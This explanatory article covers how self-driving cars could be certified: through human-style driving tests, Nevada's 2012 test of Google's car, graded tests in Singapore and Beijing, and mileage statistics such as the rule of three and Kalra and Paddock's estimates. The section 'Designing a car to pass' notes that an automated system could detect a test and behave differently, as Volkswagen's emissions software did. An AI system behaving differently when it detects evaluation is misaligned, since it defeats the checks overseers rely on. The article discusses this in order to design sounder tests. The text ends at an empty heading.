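# Driving tests, scenario tests and road mileage as ways to certify self-driving cars

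## What does a driving test certify in a person, and what needs certifying in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car has hardware and software that can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Engineers call this an automated driving system (ADS). Companies already run self-driving taxis in several US cities, including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Someone has to judge whether these cars drive safely enough to be there. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that the companies, universities and research institutes working on the problem have not agreed on a method.

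To get a driving licence, a person must be old enough, see well enough, pass a theory test on the rules of the road, and then pass a driving test of less than an hour with an examiner. Many places restrict new drivers for a while, for example by banning them from driving late at night. Drivers who later break the rules face penalties and can lose their licence. Whether a self-driving car could be certified in the same way depends on what the short driving test establishes about a person.

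### The British road test

In Great Britain most people can start learning to drive at 17, and they take the theory test before the road test. The road test lasts around 40 minutes, according to the government's guidance for candidates, *What happens during the test*. It starts with an eyesight check, and a candidate who cannot read a modern number plate from 20 metres fails immediately. The examiner asks two questions about vehicle safety, one before the drive and one during it. The candidate drives in varied traffic, pulls out from behind a parked vehicle, starts on a hill and does one of three reversing exercises. The examiner may also ask for an emergency stop. For about 20 minutes the candidate drives independently, following a sat nav or road signs, and a wrong turning does not count as a fault. The routes are not published and do not include motorways.

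A candidate can pass with up to 15 "driving faults", but no serious or dangerous ones (*Driving test faults and your result*). Examiners tell these apart by how much danger the candidate caused. The *Guide to assessment and marking* from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the test, gives the example of a candidate pulling out of a junction. If the candidate looks properly but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, making it slow down without endangering anyone, that is a driving fault. A candidate who pulls out without looking properly commits a serious fault, even if the road happens to be clear. If the examiner has to step in to prevent a collision, the fault is dangerous. Breaking the law, such as by ignoring a red light, is a serious fault, and a small fault that the candidate keeps repeating can become one. In June 2026, candidates failed 48% of tests.

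Much of this depends on the examiner's judgement. Examiners compare the candidate's driving with what a "safe and competent driver" would do, and DVSA acknowledges that no guide can cover every situation. It relies on training and supervision to keep examiners consistent, but also expects them to adjust to the candidate. Someone returning after a driving ban takes a longer test, of about 70 minutes, and will often use gaps in traffic that a learner would let pass. Examiners should not mark them down for that.

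The examiner sees a small sample of mostly ordinary driving, and cannot arrange for a child to run out from behind a van or for fog to come down. Yet a person who passes may drive on a motorway, at night or in snow that same day. This is reasonable only because nearly every candidate already has abilities and motives that the test does not check. A 17-year-old wants to stay alive, has spent years telling people, animals and vehicles apart, and can guess that a child may follow a ball into the road.

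Most driving tests examine vision, knowledge of the rules and the physical skills of driving, according to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, a University of Michigan paper in which transport researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle argue for licensing self-driving cars.

A pass also shows that a person can drive safely, but not that they will once the examiner has gone. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, reports that 30% of road deaths that year came in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% in crashes that involved speeding. Most of the drivers responsible could presumably have stayed sober and under the speed limit for a 40-minute test. The licensing system leaves that problem to the police, courts and insurers.

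### One body of law for drivers, another for vehicles

The car used in a driving test has already been through a separate procedure under different law. In the United States, the states license drivers and register vehicles, while the federal government sets safety rules for vehicles. In 2017 guidance for state legislatures, NHTSA said this division should stay largely unchanged for ADSs.

Countries check vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, which the United Nations vehicle rules are based on, an authority approves a vehicle design before sale if it meets set requirements. The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not certify vehicles. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" before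 declaring that a vehicle complies, and faces civil penalties for violations. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, and can investigate defects and recall vehicles.

NHTSA argues in *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* that self-certification spares manufacturers the cost and delay of government testing and so brings safety improvements to market sooner. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for US carmakers, describes the US system as trusting first and verifying later, and the UN system as the reverse.

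For a self-driving car, what is checked matters more than when. Vehicle rules developed around equipment: the US standards cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags, steering columns and the like, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many of them assume a driver with a wheel and pedals. A car could meet all these standards and still drive through red lights, because stopping at them was the driver's job. Congress has passed no law that sets safety standards for automated vehicles, but companies can and do deploy them lawfully under the existing vehicle statutes, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith explains in a primer on federal policy.

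The licensing procedure, by contrast, covers driving but assumes that the driver is human. In *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018), Saripalli, who develops autonomous shuttles, points out that US rules treat the driver and the car separately, while a self-driving car combines them. Saripalli also argues that tests for people can be less demanding because people can fall back on instinct, reflexes and a sense of self-preservation.

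### What an automated driving system has to do

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what:

- At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking.
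- At Levels 1 and 2 the system steers, or controls speed, or does both, while a person supervises throughout.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must stay ready to take over when it issues a request.
- At Level 4 it does all the driving in certain conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe state without human help.
- At Level 5 it could drive wherever and whenever a competent person could.

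Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). Level 2 is common in cars on sale today. Level 3 cars are very rare, and nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The driverless taxis are Level 4.

SAE International's automation levels describe what the manufacturer intends a system to do and what it leaves to a person. No level has a performance requirement, so a system that drives badly can still be Level 4.

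The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an ADS is designed to drive. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that stays within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a lorry that carries parts by day along one prescribed route, from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A human licence has hardly anything like this. In Britain, a person who passes a test on town and country roads can then drive on almost the whole network. The maker of an ADS, however, has to state where the system can drive, and an examiner could test the system against that statement.

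An examiner can more or less take a learner's perception for granted once the learner has read a number plate, but perception is a large part of what needs certifying in an ADS. Sivak and Schoettle gave the examples of a flooded road and a fallen power line, which a person recognises at once and a sensor system may not. An ADS must also notice when conditions have moved outside its ODD and, at Level 4, must then reach a safe stop by itself, neither of which a learner has to demonstrate.

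Experience also affects human drivers and self-driving cars differently. Licensing systems restrict new drivers at first and lift the limits later because practice in easy conditions makes people better in hard ones. Sivak and Schoettle argued that this does not hold for machines, because a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, and miles driven elsewhere will not supply them. This is a little too simple for systems that learn from data, since a developer can use a fleet's miles to train a better version. But the improvement then arrives as new software, and the Congressional Research Service points out that an updated system may perform differently from the one before it. Someone therefore has to decide whether an ADS's old test result still counts after an update, whereas a person is still the same driver months after passing.

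Some of the differences favour the ADS, which does not drink or get drowsy. A human pass covers one person, but all cars with the same hardware and software version have in effect the same driver, so a good result for one would apply to the whole fleet, though the fleet would also share any fault.

### How often human drivers crash

Any claim that an ADS is safe enough invites comparison with people, and people crash rarely for each mile they drive. Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. Dividing that distance by the counts from NHTSA gives these averages:

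| Event on US roads, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 6,180,241 | 533,000 |
| Person injured | 2,422,195 | 1.36 million |
| Crash with injuries but no deaths | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million |
| Person killed | 39,254 | 84 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 91 million |

Deaths have become rarer since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or one death per 98 million miles. The full-year rate may well be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05.

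These figures count crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate for an individual driver is higher. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit organisation, lists 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, or one for every 301,000 miles that a vehicle travels. With 241 million licensed drivers, the average American driver covers some 13,700 miles a year. At that rate, a driver would be in a police-reported crash about once in 22 years and would take around 6,100 years to drive the average distance travelled per death.

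A driving test covers a tiny fraction of those distances, about 13 miles if it lasts 40 minutes at an average of 20 miles an hour. If candidates crashed at the average US rate, an examiner would see a police-reported crash in roughly one test out of 22,600. Examiners therefore cannot measure crash risk directly, so they infer it from the faults they see.

Crash figures for human drivers are uncertain because many crashes are never reported to the police. The IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. When the National Safety Council adds an estimate for unreported crashes, the number of vehicles involved rises from 10.9 million to 23.3 million, or one for every 141,000 miles. Its injury count is twice NHTSA's because it includes every injury that led to a medical consultation. The Council also counts 42,789 deaths to NHTSA's 39,254,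 because NHTSA excludes deaths more than 30 days after the crash and those away from public roads. Claiming that an ADS is safer than a person therefore requires choosing which of these figures to compare it with.

### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers and regulators have considered three kinds of evidence about how an ADS drives. The first is a licence-style test, a fixed examination of driving behaviour that a system must pass before it may use public roads. Researchers have been proposing such tests for years. The second is a mileage record, which compares a fleet's crash rate per mile with a human benchmark, the crash rate of people on the same kinds of road. The record should preferably use rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The number of miles needed follows from the rates above. The third is scenario testing. A scenario is a described traffic situation,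 such as a car cutting in, and a tester can vary its speeds and distances to make many test cases on a track or in simulation. The manufacturer then builds the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

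## Who has proposed a driving test for self-driving cars, and has any car taken one?

Researchers and road-safety bodies in the United States and Europe have proposed a driving test for self-driving cars since at least 2015. A Google car had already taken one in May 2012, when two Nevada officials rode in the back through Las Vegas, filled in a form about how the car drove, and decided that it had passed.

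### Sivak and Schoettle's case for a test

Authorities test human drivers because people differ in eyesight, knowledge and skill. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued that self-driving cars would differ too, because each manufacturer would choose its own sensors, maps and software.

Sivak and Schoettle also doubted that the cars of the time were ready. Some prototypes struggled in rain, others drifted over the centre line on bends in good weather, and Google had no plans to offer its cars in snowy places soon. Outsiders could learn little from the miles the cars had already driven. Google's cars had driven 1.2 million miles, but all the mileage the company had disclosed was in and around Mountain View, California, and Austin, Texas, which it had mapped in detail, and nobody outside the company knew how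 much of it was at night. One self-driving car had crossed the country on a route that avoided mountains, but a person had driven 34 of the 3,400 miles, and they wanted to know what had happened during that stretch.

Some parts of the human test would be easy for a machine. A camera can pass a strict test of visual acuity, and a computer can store the traffic laws of all 50 states and use GPS to work out which ones apply. Recognising what the camera sees is harder, and no US state tests it in people. Sivak and Schoettle cited CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, as evidence that computers needed a recognition test. That evidence is now out of date, but the case for a test does not depend on it, since an examiner still has to check any ability the machine might lack.

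A self-driving car that obeys the law can be a hazard, for example if it joins a motorway at exactly the speed limit when everyone else is going much faster. One Google car, meeting a roundabout for the first time, kept going round it, presumably because the drivers around it were too aggressive. Google was therefore programming its cars to cut corners, edge into junctions and cross double yellow lines, as people do. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a car should pass a test by obeying the law or by disobeying it, and left the question open. Human examiners can use their judgement for much of this during a test, but whoever writes a fixed test for machines has to decide in advance how far a car may break the law.

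Sivak and Schoettle object to licensing machines in stages, arguing that easy miles do not prepare a machine for hard ones. The limits that US states place on new drivers illustrate this objection most clearly. Most states forbid any use of a mobile phone on a restricted licence because beginners need all their attention for driving, but an ADS is not short of attention even in its first mile. New drivers generally may not drive alone at night until they have practised by day, but driving by day does not give an ADS sensors that work in the dark.

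They allowed one exception, a provisional licence. If a manufacturer was confident about its cars except at night and in snow, for example, a car could take a test covering the other conditions and receive a licence that excluded those two. Once the manufacturer had better hardware or software, the updated car could take an unrestricted test. This was a special case at the end of the 2015 paper, but any licence for a driverless taxi would now have to be provisional in this sense, because a Level 4 system drives only within its ODD.

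### Later proposals

The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, proposed a driving test in 2016, and the French road safety agency proposed one in 2018. According to the Australian motoring site carsales, the Council was concerned about how automated cars would deal with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Its head, Antonio Avenoso, wanted an EU framework broad enough to cover future systems, so that regulators would not have to catch up again.

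Missy Cummings, an engineer who ran a robotics laboratory, wanted to test driverless cars' vision first. Cummings told Marketplace (2018) that the cars' perception systems were deeply flawed and that regulators should establish vision tests for them. A useful test would check whether the system can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and detect both in poor light. Reading a number plate from 20 metres would not be a suitable test because, as Sivak and Schoettle pointed out, cameras have no trouble with sharpness. Cummings also wrote a book chapter on how to adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems.

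In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Saripalli suggested modelling the driving test for self-driving cars on drug trials. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, also wanted regulators to approve cars in stages, as they do drugs, and to license each car as both a vehicle and a driver. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) described a programme with "gates" at each step of development, like those for pilots and ships' officers. It would combine simulations, road tests and third-party review, and the licence could be limited to certain areas, speeds and conditions.

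These staged schemes differ considerably from a driving test. In a drug trial, researchers track what happens to a few patients and add more if the results are good. Staged approval for cars would likewise come to depend on outcomes on the road, whereas a driving examiner only watches how a candidate drives.

Henry Liu's proposal is closer to the human test. Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, led its testing centre for self-driving vehicles, which includes a mock town called Mcity with a traffic light and a roundabout. In October 2024 he called on the US government to develop a national driver's test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. According to Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, Liu wanted the test to cover basic skills in the traffic situations where the manufacturer wants to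 use the vehicle. It should check that the vehicle can turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and notice and yield to a small pedestrian crossing the road. Liu preferred a regulation but was open to a voluntary test.

Liu argued that US regulation is reactive, because the government investigates only after something serious has happened, and that a test would keep the worst systems off the road beforehand. Liu also expected a test to strengthen public confidence, so that developers would meet less resistance from cities.

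Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, put even more weight on acceptance in a fuller proposal, *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, published in The Hill in 2025. They cited a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which only 13% of drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten were afraid of one. The US Department of Transportation had just announced a policy to speed up deployment, and they complained that it contained no national standard for testing safety. The government's other plan, AV STEP, was only a voluntary scheme for review and reporting. Liu and McGuire proposed a two-part test, which their group had built at Michigan, and said industry or third parties could run it at any suitable site. Manufacturers would self-certify after their vehicles passed, so the proposal would fit into the existing US system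 without a new approval authority.

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may do more to build trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists. They may well be right about how people would react, but a familiar exam could reassure the public whether or not it identified the safer cars, so its popularity is no evidence that it works. If it passed unsafe systems, the confidence it created would be a further problem.

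### Nevada's test of Google's car

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tested Google's car on 1 May 2012 and announced almost immediately that it had passed. The details came out in 2014, after the magazine IEEE Spectrum used freedom of information law to obtain the driving log and e-mails about the test. Harris describes these records in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*.

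The car was a Toyota Prius. Chris Urmson of Google sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong, with another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, beside him. The examiners in the back seat were Bruce Breslow, who then headed the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing for the state. Their form listed common traffic situations, and for each one they marked whether the car drove itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed over to him completely.

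The drive covered 22 kilometres (about 14 miles), roughly as far as a British learner might drive in a 40-minute test. The car drove without problems in ordinary traffic. It handled four-way stops around the Strip and the convention centre, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway. When a cyclist weaved in front of it, the car dropped back and then passed safely. It also correctly anticipated a pedestrian who ran across the street. Breslow's only complaint was that the car was perhaps "overly cautious" when approaching some traffic lights.

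The car did worse at roadworks. At a partly closed road, it switched back and forth between automated and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. Wojcik recorded that it also needed help with some turns, but didn't note why. Google's engineers took control twice in all. A learner driver would have failed the test in Britain if someone else had to take control twice, and presumably in Nevada too.

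Google chose the test route, in an area that it had already mapped, and the DMV agreed. The drive included no roundabouts, and the examiners' form also shows no test at railway crossings or in school zones. Google had told the DMV beforehand that it required its human drivers to take over at railway crossings without signals, and that roundabouts were particularly challenging because many other drivers did not know the rules. Breslow accepted this, reasoning in an e-mail to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a traffic circle if the applicant said that its vehicle could not do them yet. Google's cars also did not drive in snow, ice or dense fog, all of which were unlikely in Las Vegas in May. Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars had coped well with rain in California and could use roundabouts safely, though the assurance about roundabouts seems to conflict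 with Breslow's e-mail.

Google influenced more than the route. Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV*, which summarises a series of reports by Harris, says the company lobbied for different tests from those the DMV wanted and for reporting different accident figures.

After a second drive in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the country's first licence for testing a self-driving vehicle. On 4 May the Prius received red and gold plates numbered AU-001. State officials said the two drives showed that the car was as safe as a human driver or perhaps safer, according to KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*. Breslow added that the car got "honked at more often because it's being safe". The drives could not support a comparison with human drivers, because they were far too short to measure a crash rate and a person had to take over twice during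 the first one.

Nevada's decision to license the cars was more reasonable than what officials said about it, because the licence permitted so little. Engadget's *Nevada lets Google's driverless car hit the open road* (2012) reported that each of Google's three test cars had to carry at least two people, one ready to take the wheel and another watching a computer screen. The licence was therefore more like a learner's permit, and the examiners had seen enough to conclude that the car could practise under supervision. Google hardly used the licence. The company moved most of its testing to California, and when the licence ran out in May 2013, it did not renew it for at least eight months.

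### Tests in Asia, and one by a manufacturer

Liu pointed out in 2024 that third parties already give self-driving vehicles basic tests in Europe and China, as Krisher reported. Singapore and Beijing have used tests that developers take in stages.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority requires a vehicle to pass an assessment on a closed circuit before its developer may test it on public roads. The circuit, which opened in 2017, imitates the city's streets, with signals, crossings and bus stops. A vehicle that passes this first stage may be tested on the roads with a safety driver aboard who can take over.

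Beijing introduced a graded testing system in 2018. A vehicle takes tests on a closed course and receives a grade from T1 to T5, with more difficult traffic situations at the higher grades. The city also graded the public roads it opened for trials, and a vehicle's grade determined which roads it could use. Here too, the early passes allowed only supervised testing. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, obtained T3 plates in 2018 and T4 plates the next year, with safety drivers still in the cars.

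The authorities in Nevada, Singapore and Beijing all used a behavioural test to decide whether a car could start learning on public roads with a person in charge, whereas a human driving test decides whether a learner can drive without supervision.

Hyundai has announced that a robotaxi version of its Ioniq 5 passed a "Simulated Driver's License Test" in Nevada. The company organised the test itself and gave the car an imitation licence. The motoring site Torque News then checked whether a robotaxi could pass the real test in Massachusetts. It concluded that none ever could, however well it drove, because the procedure is designed for human applicants, starting with the exam for a learner's permit. A state that wanted to license machines would have to write a new test.

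### What an examiner takes for granted

A driving examiner infers untested abilities from tested ones, which works for people because those who have the tested abilities also have the others. For example, someone who can merge into fast traffic and give way to a swerving cyclist can also find a way past some traffic cones. In Las Vegas, Google's car merged into fast traffic and gave way to a swerving cyclist, but stopped when it reached traffic cones.

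Other professions rely on the same inference. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a study from the University of Maryland, says the US Navy uses an engineering process to clear an aircraft to fly, but relies largely on trust to qualify its pilots. The study explains that a commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting the pilot to decide well when something abnormal happens. Nobody could test a pilot on every abnormal event.

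An examiner has much less reason to trust software in this way. IDA, a research institute that advises the US Department of Defense, warns that autonomous machines will need explicit tests, perhaps of new kinds, for failures that human training and common sense have always prevented. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposes that certifiers start by going through what a human licence assesses and deciding how to assess each item in software, which may need a different method. They should also look for human characteristics that the licence requires but never checks. Vision tests of the kind Cummings wanted would cover one of these. It is hard to know when the list is complete, because people rarely notice abilities that everyone has.

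A human licence also has a minimum age. A 12-year-old who drives superbly and knows all the rules still cannot get a licence, because we doubt that a child will recognise when something is wrong, stop in time or allow for other people's mistakes. The road test does not measure this kind of maturity, so the age limit serves as a crude substitute. An ADS has no meaningful age, so the nearest equivalent is evidence of how carefully its engineers designed and checked it, which an examiner cannot see during a road test. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has pressed Congress for this kind of evidence. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he says that the only viable way to get safety is for companies to follow the best practices in their own industry's standards.

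Supporters of a test reply that it is only a minimum bar. Liu compared it to the human test, which keeps incompetent drivers off the road, and acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. Liu argued that a basic competency test shouldn't hold any company back, because one confident enough to deploy its cars widely should find it easy.

This reply is a good one for cars that fail the test. A car that does not stop for a small child on a test track should not be on the road, whatever else it can do. But for cars that pass, the reply gives up the analogy with the human licence, because a person's pass is enough to let them drive alone. If a machine's pass shows only that it is not hopeless, someone needs other grounds for letting it drive without supervision. And the easier the test is for serious companies, the less it helps a regulator judge which of them is safer.

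### Designing a car to pass

Developers who know the test can design for it. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully switch on their pollution controls only during those tests.

This can happen without cheating. A developer whose car fails a test will naturally work on the failed case until the car passes. Learner drivers do the same, but practising on one roundabout makes them better at roundabouts in general, whereas engineers can fix a car's behaviour at one junction, in one set of conditions, without improving it at the next. Google's choice of a route it had already mapped was legitimate, and the DMV knew about it, but it meant the examiners learned little about how the car would manage elsewhere in the city.

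The usual remedy is to vary the cases at random. An examiner can decide on the day how fast the other car approaches, how large the gap is and when the pedestrian steps out. Varying even a few such quantities produces too many combinations to prepare for one by one. A developer who does prepare for all of them has built a car that copes with pedestrians stepping out, which is the ability the test is meant to check. Liu and McGuire's licensing test has roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios to draw from. The British driving test's unpublished routes provide a modest version of the same protection.

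Randomising test cases works better against over-preparation than against deceit. Volkswagen's software only had to detect that an emissions test was under way, whatever its details. A self-driving car always tracks its location, and there are few test tracks, so its software could also detect a test. To catch a system that behaved differently on a track, examiners would need to test it on ordinary roads without warning, or compare its results with how the fleet drives in service. Even when developers are honest, randomising does not test a car in situations outside the range that the examiners thought of.

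### Software updates

An ADS may change within weeks of passing a test, as its developer corrects mistakes, adds roads or replaces a component. A change that improves one behaviour can make another worse.

The obvious answer is to retest the car after an update. Under Sivak and Schoettle's proposed provisional licence, a car could get a full licence only by passing a new test after its update. Retesting is more practical for machines than for people because one car can take the test for the whole fleet.

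Even so, somebody has to decide which updates require a new test. If even a spelling correction on the passenger screen required one, developers would put off useful changes, including safety fixes. But developers allowed to decide would have a reason to classify large changes as small. Frequent retesting also makes it easier to prepare for the test, because each attempt shows the developer more of what the examiners look for, so a regulator would need a steady supply of new test cases.

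Cars change even when their software does not. Sivak and Schoettle's discussion of machine vision assumed that owners would keep all the sensors clean and in good working order. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) told a Senate committee that vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast the standards they were certified to and the companies that made them. Smith argued that no one-time test, certification or approval can be enough, because safety is a commitment for as long as the vehicle is in use. Retesting a car after each software update would meet only part of that commitment.

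### One fault in a whole fleet

The cars in a fleet share the same faults, as IDA also notes, so wrongly passing an ADS can do far more harm than wrongly passing a learner.

Suppose a self-driving system makes a dangerous mistake in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 miles. An average American driver with the same weakness would meet that situation about once in seven years. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet it about once a day. A 14-mile driving test would almost certainly miss it, unless the examiners had thought to stage it.

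In May 2025, for example, Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet of driverless taxis, recalled more than a thousand vehicles that shared a fault making them prone to minor collisions. According to a summary by Mcity, Liu told NBC News that the recall pointed to an unsolved, fundamental scientific problem, though it was not a major setback for Waymo or the industry.

The reply is that a correction spreads through the fleet as well. Bauranov (2026), a former aviation safety researcher, points out in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that a self-driving car records what happened in enough detail to replay it, so investigators can find the cause faster than after a plane crash. The company can then send out the fix as software. By contrast, one human driver's narrow escape at a junction does not teach other drivers to take more care there.

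But a company can fix only what it has noticed, and someone may get hurt before it does. Bauranov also finds that each company treats its failures as its own concern, so other companies don't learn from them. Robotaxis from different companies have repeated the same dangerous manoeuvres, such as continuing to move after hitting something. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have a power like the US aviation regulator's. When one operator's vehicles show a hazardous failure, the agency could order all operators to test for it, correct it and demonstrate the correction by a deadline. One way to do this could be a licence-style test that adds each newly discovered failure as a case every fleet must pass. The test would improve over time, but each case would be added only after a vehicle had failed.

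### Testing the car or judging the company

Smith doubts that the car is the right thing to examine. In Smith's view the company drives its vehicles, using software and human staff, so a vehicle is only as safe as the company. After a crash, it is possible to evaluate how the vehicle performed if the data are available and credible, but it is much harder to establish beforehand that a vehicle is safe. Smith therefore proposes assessing whether the company is trustworthy. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it believes this is reasonably safe. It is candid about failures, and after one it corrects the immediate fault and looks for related risks.

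An assessment of a company's trustworthiness covers much that a driving test leaves out, including maintenance, remote staff and what the company does when something goes wrong. It is also hard to turn into a decision, because trustworthiness has no pass mark and a company can prepare for questions about its candour as easily as for a drive around Las Vegas. Nevada's officials relied on both kinds of evidence in 2012. They watched the car drive in dry weather but took Google's word for how it handled rain. They could have checked Google's claims by waiting for a wet day or choosing a route with a roundabout.

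## How many miles of driving would it take to show that a self-driving car is safe?

A regulator could count crashes instead of relying on an examiner's impression or a company's word. If an ADS drives far enough with few enough crashes, the regulator can conclude that it is safe without knowing how it works. The difficulty is driving far enough, because even a dangerous car can usually drive a short way without crashing, which makes a short clean record weak evidence.

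### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, F, of crashing in each mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. If F is high, a long run without a crash is unlikely, so a car that has completed one probably has a lower F.

Statisticians usually reject any crash rate that would have produced a crash-free run this long less than 5% of the time. The highest rate F they cannot reject satisfies (1 − F)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = −2.996. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F, so F is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if no event occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

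For a driving test of 15 miles without a crash, the limit is 3/15, or one crash every 5 miles. (The approximation is a little rough at such a short distance, and the exact answer is one every 5.5 miles.) American vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles, so a crash-free test cannot rule out that the car crashes 60,000 times as often as people do. To bring the limit down to the human rate, the car would have to drive about 900,000 miles, the length of 60,000 driving tests, without a crash.

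### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

The best-known estimates of the miles needed come from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), first published as a report by their employer, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That was too little driving to show whether the cars would injure or kill people less often than human drivers did, so Kalra and Paddock estimated how many miles would be enough.

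They began with a car that never fails. Solving the equation above for n, with a confidence level C in place of 95%, gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

where F is now the rate the car has to beat. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, n is 2.996 divided by that number, or 275 million miles without a single death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. Such a fleet covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years.

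The required distance depends on how much confidence a regulator wants. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles. Requiring 99% would raise it to 422 million.

A real fleet will have crashes, and eventually deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before anyone can estimate its failure rate to within 20%. When events occur at random, a count of x events has a typical error of about √x, and a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on each side. That margin equals 20% of x when x is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. A fleet that kills people at the same rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths.

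Their remaining question was how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than people, if it really is 20% safer. There are two ways to go wrong. A regulator might approve a car that is no better than people, or fail to recognise one that is better. Kalra and Paddock limited the chance of the first mistake to 5% and the second to 20%, which leads to

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

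where H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 20%. With H at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and λ at 0.872, n is 11.3 billion miles. Guarding only against the first mistake would reduce this to 5 billion, but then a car that was 20% safer would have only an even chance of showing it.

They made the same calculations for injuries and crashes. In brackets are the years their 100 cars would need:

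| What the driving must show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
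| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

All nine distances in the table follow from the formulas. Elsewhere in the paper, Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. That would put the true human rate at 475 crashes per 100 million miles, but they use 382, which implies that about half go unreported. This inconsistency doesn't affect the table, which uses only reported crashes.

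The claim that a self-driving car needs billions of miles of driving to show it is safe applies to deaths. A company could compare its cars' rate of reported crashes with that of human drivers after tens of millions of miles, and their rate of injuries after somewhat more. These comparisons are useful, but a car might have few minor crashes and still make a rare, deadly mistake.

A fleet that drives 11.3 billion miles at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles would be involved in crashes that kill about 99 people. At the human rate, about 124 people would die over the same distance. The evidence that the fleet is safer would consist largely of those 99 deaths, so this method could hardly serve as a test before approval.

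The RAND report and the journal version have the same formulas and table. The journal version adds warnings that test miles must include the same mix of conditions as human driving and that developers will probably change the cars during the test.

### How much safer the car is

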